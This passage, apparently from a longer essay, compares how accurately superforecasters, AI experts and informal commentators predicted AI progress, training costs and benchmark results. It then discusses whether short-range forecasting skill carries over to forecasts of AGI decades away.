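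Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and progress accelerates sharply. It predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. In early 2026, its writers graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

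The scenario's predictions were therefore too early, the opposite error from that of the XPT's superforecasters. The scenario described one fast but plausible course of events rather than a median forecast, and some of its writers expected slower progress. Still, it shows that people with good forecasting records who think hard and write at great length about AI can be too early as well as too late.

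### Who was closer, and who gets remembered

Only four of these quantities have both a tournament forecast and an earlier one from outside a tournament.

| Quantity | Earlier forecast | XPT superforecasters | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | Cotra: $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $490 million in 2025 | Cotra |
| FLOP per dollar | Cotra: 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by chip price in 2023, 1.0 × 10¹⁸ by Grok 4's training cost | Depends on the measure |
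| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | Cotra: 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.75 years for image recognition, up to 2022 | Superforecasters |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano: 8%; Yudkowsky: at least 16% | 2.3% | Happened | Yudkowsky, then Christiano |

The earlier forecasters were more accurate in the two clearest cases, but people are more likely to remember a bold forecast if it came true. Suppose 100 commentators each make a prediction with a 10% chance of being right, and readers cite each correct prediction five times as often as each wrong one. If ten predictions come true, there will be 50 citations of correct predictions for every 90 of wrong ones. About 36% of the predictions a reader sees cited will then be correct, although only 10% of all the predictions were.

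The four cases differ in how exposed they are to this problem. Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with the XPT's in 2023, before anyone had trained Grok 4, and included every input for which the tournament had a matching question, so none was selected because Cotra had been right. The Olympiad forecasts are more exposed. Christiano and Yudkowsky published their numbers in advance, but they discussed many possible predictions, and fewer people would quote this one if the systems had solved three problems instead of five. Other commentators must also have made Olympiad forecasts that nobody has collected.

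The AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* avoid the problem in another way, because their organisers and writers graded every prediction, including the failures, as the tournaments did. Judging informal forecasters fairly would require a list of everything they had predicted by some date, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

Cotra's forecast of training costs and Yudkowsky's forecast of the Olympiad also succeeded for related reasons. Developers spent far more on AI than the superforecasters expected, and larger budgets helped to produce systems that could do difficult mathematics. Anyone who expected rapid investment and rapid progress would have looked accurate on both. The two results are therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill than two independent successes would be. If investors had lost interest in AI for a time, the same people would have looked reckless.

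## Whether accuracy over a few years says anything about decades

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2060, so readers have to judge AGI forecasters by their other forecasts. Superforecasters have the best record, but it consists almost entirely of short-range questions. The case for trusting their AI timelines depends on whether their skill at those questions extends to distant ones.

### How superforecasters earned the name

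The Good Judgment Project competed from 2011 to 2015. Its forecasters predicted, for example, whether the European Union would make Serbia a candidate for membership by the end of 2011, and whether gold would trade above $1,850 an ounce on a particular day. Most questions concerned politics or economics, and most resolved between a month and a year after they opened.

Some of the top 2% of several thousand volunteers will have been lucky, so the group's scores should fall back toward the average the next year. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* reports a correlation of about 0.65 between volunteers' accuracy in one year and the next. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% are on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With that correlation, they should be about 1.6 above it a year later. Only about a quarter of them should still be in the top 2%, but the book reports that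 about 70% were.

One reason may be that the project put its superforecasters into elite teams. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues report that they stayed highly accurate for two years after selection. The researchers attribute this to ability, practice and motivation as well as the teams, and conclude that the project partly found and partly made its superforecasters. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' combined forecasts were also more accurate than other forecasters' combined forecasts, with a Brier score 25% lower (0.146 compared with 0.195).

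Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This is good evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to forecasts most of a year ahead. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) argues that replacing experts with forecasters is worth the political drawbacks only if good forecasting carries over to other areas. Forecasting AGI would require that skill to carry over to another subject and to a horizon dozens of times longer.

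Superforecasters' expected advantage on long-range questions depends on how strongly accuracy on those questions correlates with accuracy on short-range ones. If the correlation were 0.65, the top 2% would keep their lead of 1.6 standard deviations. If it were 0.1, their lead would be 0.24, which would still be useful but would hardly justify dismissing other people's evidence. Nobody has measured this correlation for superforecasters, because the project selected the first of them little more than a decade ago.

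### Forecasts that researchers checked years later

Tetlock studied longer-range forecasts before his work on superforecasters. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Their accuracy fell towards chance by about five years out.

Some subjects may stay predictable for longer than others. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

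That last result is mildly encouraging for the XPT's AI experts, who did better than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks. If AI resembles nuclear proliferation, their advantage could last. But the researchers chose things that seldom change, to give forecasters a fair chance over 25 years, whereas AI has been changing very quickly. The study also predates superforecasters, so it cannot show how they would have done.

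The XPT's organisers did not expect much accuracy decades ahead. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues discuss the objection that long-range accuracy soon falls to chance, and accept that the most useful participants will probably be people who update well over short ranges. They argue that tournaments would be worth running even if they improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. That justifies holding a tournament but gives no reason to prefer its dates for AGI.

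Older forecasts are difficult to use as evidence. Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, searched for forecasts of ten years or more that he could score, and described the difficulties in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019). Many were too vague to judge or concerned facts that nobody had recorded, and few came with probabilities. There was usually no simple baseline to compare them with, so a high success rate might only mean that the predictions were easy. The forecasters' incentives to be accurate were generally weak or unclear.

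In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. The panel considered about 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. "Very likely" is vague, so it is hard to say how overconfident Kahn and Wiener were, and judges could disagree about whether an innovation had arrived. Still, Albright's explanation for the difference between fields is relevant to AI. He argued that computing had improved along steady trends for decades, which made its future easier to predict.

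### Accuracy and views on risk in the XPT

Participants in the XPT answered both near-term and distant questions. After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold distinctive views about the risks.

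In these data, therefore, siding with the better short-range forecasters doesn't help settle the dispute over AI. The result also doesn't show whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range accuracy, because researchers would need to know which risk forecasts were right to test that. Even if the accurate quarter had all given low forecasts, a reader would have had to assume that skill carries over before treating this as evidence of low risk.

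A real link between accuracy and views could also be hidden by luck. An observed correlation is roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the risk forecasts)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences rather than chance. If it is 0.3 for accuracy on 38 questions, many of them related, and 0.8 for views on risk, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15. In a group of 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that large about one time in twenty, so the institute could easily have missed the true correlation.

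The mix of subjects may also have hidden a link between accuracy and forecasts of AI risk. People who expected fast technological progress did well on the AI questions and badly on the climate ones. If the same people also expected more danger from AI, their successes and failures would partly cancel out in an overall accuracy score. Correlating AI risk forecasts with accuracy on the AI questions alone would avoid this, but only a few of those questions have resolved, and they largely depend on the same trend.

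Risk forecasts are also a poor guide to timelines, because a person can expect AGI soon and think it safe. The closing survey asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 (closing survey) | 1% | 6% |

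Both groups gave higher risk estimates when they assumed an early AGI, so timelines do matter to their views. But the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters' when both had to assume the same deadline, so most of the disagreement about risk must come from something other than the date. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, and suggested this might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. A near-zero correlation between accuracy and that belief doesn't show whether accurate forecasters expect AGI sooner or later than others do.

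### Expecting little change

Much of a superforecaster's skill is starting from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and adjusting it cautiously. This works well in geopolitics because most governments survive the year and most border disputes do not become wars. A forecaster who starts from "probably no change" therefore avoids overreacting to headlines.

The habit is riskier when a quantity grows by a constant percentage. Suppose something doubles every year and a cautious forecaster expects it to grow by only 50% a year. After one year her forecast is 25% too low, which may still look accurate. After eight years the quantity has grown 256-fold, but she expected 26-fold, so her forecast is too low by a factor of ten. A record of forecasts on questions lasting less than a year would barely show this error.

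The XPT's forecasts of spending on the largest training run fit this pattern. Hadshar inferred the growth rates below from the XPT forecasters' ranges for 2024 and 2050 and compared them with the default range in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. The last column shows what each range would amount to over eight years.

| | Growth per year | Growth over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 6.4–11% | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
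| XPT experts | 5.7–19.5% | 1.6- to 4.2-fold |
| Epoch AI | 34–91% | 10- to 180-fold |

The XPT and Epoch AI ranges do not overlap, even though the XPT's are meant to cover 90% of the possibilities and Epoch AI's only 80%. The experts were also wrong, despite their specialist knowledge. On a related question about the efficiency of image-recognition training, one team noted in its rationale that a 44-fold improvement is hard to sustain and that such rates usually return to the average. Another team thought base rates were of little use for this question, because stagnation seemed as plausible as further exponential growth.

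*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says the XPT's superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. It cites the failed computing forecasts as a reason to put less weight on these superforecasters, and notes that they lacked expertise in AI and answered before ChatGPT was released.

But the superforecasters had a good reason to distrust exponential trends. A 2018 OpenAI analysis found that the largest training runs were doubling in size every few months. One XPT team calculated that if this had continued, the largest run would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, and $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. The team compared those figures with the $4.6 million cost of GPT-3. If the record for 2024 was GPT-4.5, which may have cost about $400 million, a forecast that extended the 2018 trend would have been too high by a factor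 of 500, while the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was too low by a factor of 11.

The team was right that the old trend had broken but wrong to expect a near standstill, since slower exponential growth was also possible. A base rate can be a growth rate as well as a level. The tournament's other results suggest that forecasters should have used growth rates more often, since simply extending current trends beat most individual participants. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues had proposed training people to distinguish stable systems, which correct themselves, from unstable ones, in which growth causes more growth. AI investment is probably unstable in this sense for as long as better systems bring in more money, but nobody knows when the money or the electricity will run out.

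### The record of predictions that came too early

Superforecasters can answer that people who expected rapid progress in AI have usually been wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts.

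Some XPT teams relied on this history. In one rationale that Hadshar reproduces, the team wrote that its members disagreed mainly about whether to project from the past year or two, or to take the "long view" that optimists had been making failed predictions for about 75 years.

The history of failed AGI predictions is weaker evidence of a bias toward early dates than it looks. A prediction that AGI would arrive by 1985 failed in 1985, but nobody can show that a prediction of 2100 is too late until AGI arrives. Every date proved wrong so far was therefore too early, and this would be true even if forecasters as a group had no bias. The record does show that some confident experts were badly wrong and that the feeling that AGI is about twenty years away deserves little trust.

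Predictions about narrower milestones can prove too early or too late even before AGI exists. Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Since 2021, forecasters have more often expected progress later than it came, at least on language and mathematics benchmarks. A forecaster in 2022 who corrected for the errors of the 1960s could easily overcorrect, because those errors were made by different people working with far less computing power.

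### Whether benchmark scores carry over to work

The superforecasters' date for advanced AI could still be right even though they underestimated progress on benchmarks. For example, a forecaster in 2022 might have expected AI to master competition mathematics in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2060. If AI mastered the mathematics in 2025 and she still thought AGI would take another thirty years, she would need to move her date to 2055. If she instead decided that the mathematics was easier than she had thought, and so was weaker evidence of general ability, she could keep 2060.

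Keeping the same AGI date despite unexpectedly fast AI progress could be an excuse, but some XPT teams had given reasons for it in advance. One team wrote in its rationale that AI in specific domains had progressed much faster than many experts predicted, but that this is not the same as AGI. Others warned that generalising is hard.

The argument depends on how well benchmark gains translate into useful work. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The AI systems they used already had high scores on programming benchmarks.

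Later evidence gives sceptics less support. In February 2026, METR reported from a follow-up with newer tools that AI was probably now speeding programmers up. It could not say by how much, partly because many programmers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests that they found the tools useful, but the first experiment showed that programmers can misjudge this. Customers' spending is stronger evidence of usefulness, and the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was nearly twice what AI Digest's respondents had forecast. However, a company can earn a lot from an assistant that is far from replacing its users.

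Benchmarks may also overstate what systems can do. Sarma and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that developers optimise for well-known tests, and that test questions have leaked into training data. They suggest watching for signs closer to real work, such as AI completing without help software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They think that if either happened, people who expect a late AGI would have to revise their assumptions.

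The superforecasters' error about training costs is harder to excuse this way than an error about a test score. Spending on computing depends on decisions by companies and investors, the sort of subject on which superforecasters built their record.

### What the XPT's 2030 questions can test

The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after participants answered. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar report these medians:

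| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| International health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030 | About 2 | About 2 |

Superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 0.85% chance that any cause would.

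Most of these questions will provide little evidence about who forecasts well. If Bostrom affirms by the deadline that AGI exists, the likelihood ratio will favour the AI experts by 9 to 1, though only five of them answered. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The absence of an AI catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by about 1.003 to 1. The two groups' median forecasts for the number of health emergencies were about the same, so the result cannot show which median was more accurate, though it can distinguish between individual forecasters.

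Questions about quantities are more useful because any outcome will show that some forecasters were closer than others. The Forecasting Research Institute lists several, including American spending on computer research and development, software and information services' share of US GDP, labour force participation in rich countries, the cost of green hydrogen, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Participants forecast some of these for both 2024 and 2030, so the institute can later check whether the people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight.

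A comparison of accuracy in 2024 and 2030 will need carefully chosen questions. Someone who thought hydrogen would be cheap in 2024 probably thought it would be cheap in 2030 too. If she is wrong both times, counting the same mistake twice would make accuracy look more persistent than it is. A better test would be whether accuracy on the 2024 climate questions predicts accuracy on the 2030 AI questions, and whether accuracy on the 2024 AI questions predicts accuracy on the 2030 climate questions. If it does, there is a general skill that lasts for eight years. If the AI experts are again the most accurate on AI but not on other subjects, knowledge of the subject matters more.

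Two of the AI questions already have problems. Training Grok 4 cost more than the superforecasters' figure for 2050, and the most expensive training run by the end of 2030 will cost at least as much. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of that year will need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The superforecasters will almost certainly do badly on the 2030 question, but for the same reason they did badly on the 2024 version.

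The other question is about how much more efficiently developers can train an image-recognition system than they could in 2012. One team extended the past trend to a 9,768-fold improvement by 2030. But according to the rationales that Hadshar reproduces, the public table for recording such results was rarely updated and had attracted no outside submissions. If researchers have stopped reporting this measure, the question will test whether forecasters foresaw that researchers would lose interest in it.

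The economic questions come closest to testing the superforecasters' caution about AI. If software's share of the economy and labour force participation stay near their old trends through 2030 despite the benchmark gains, that would support the view that AI's test scores improve much faster than its practical effects grow. A sharp departure from those trends would count against that view, particularly in software. Labour force participation is a less reliable sign because ageing populations and changes in retirement rules can move it by several percentage points regardless of AI.
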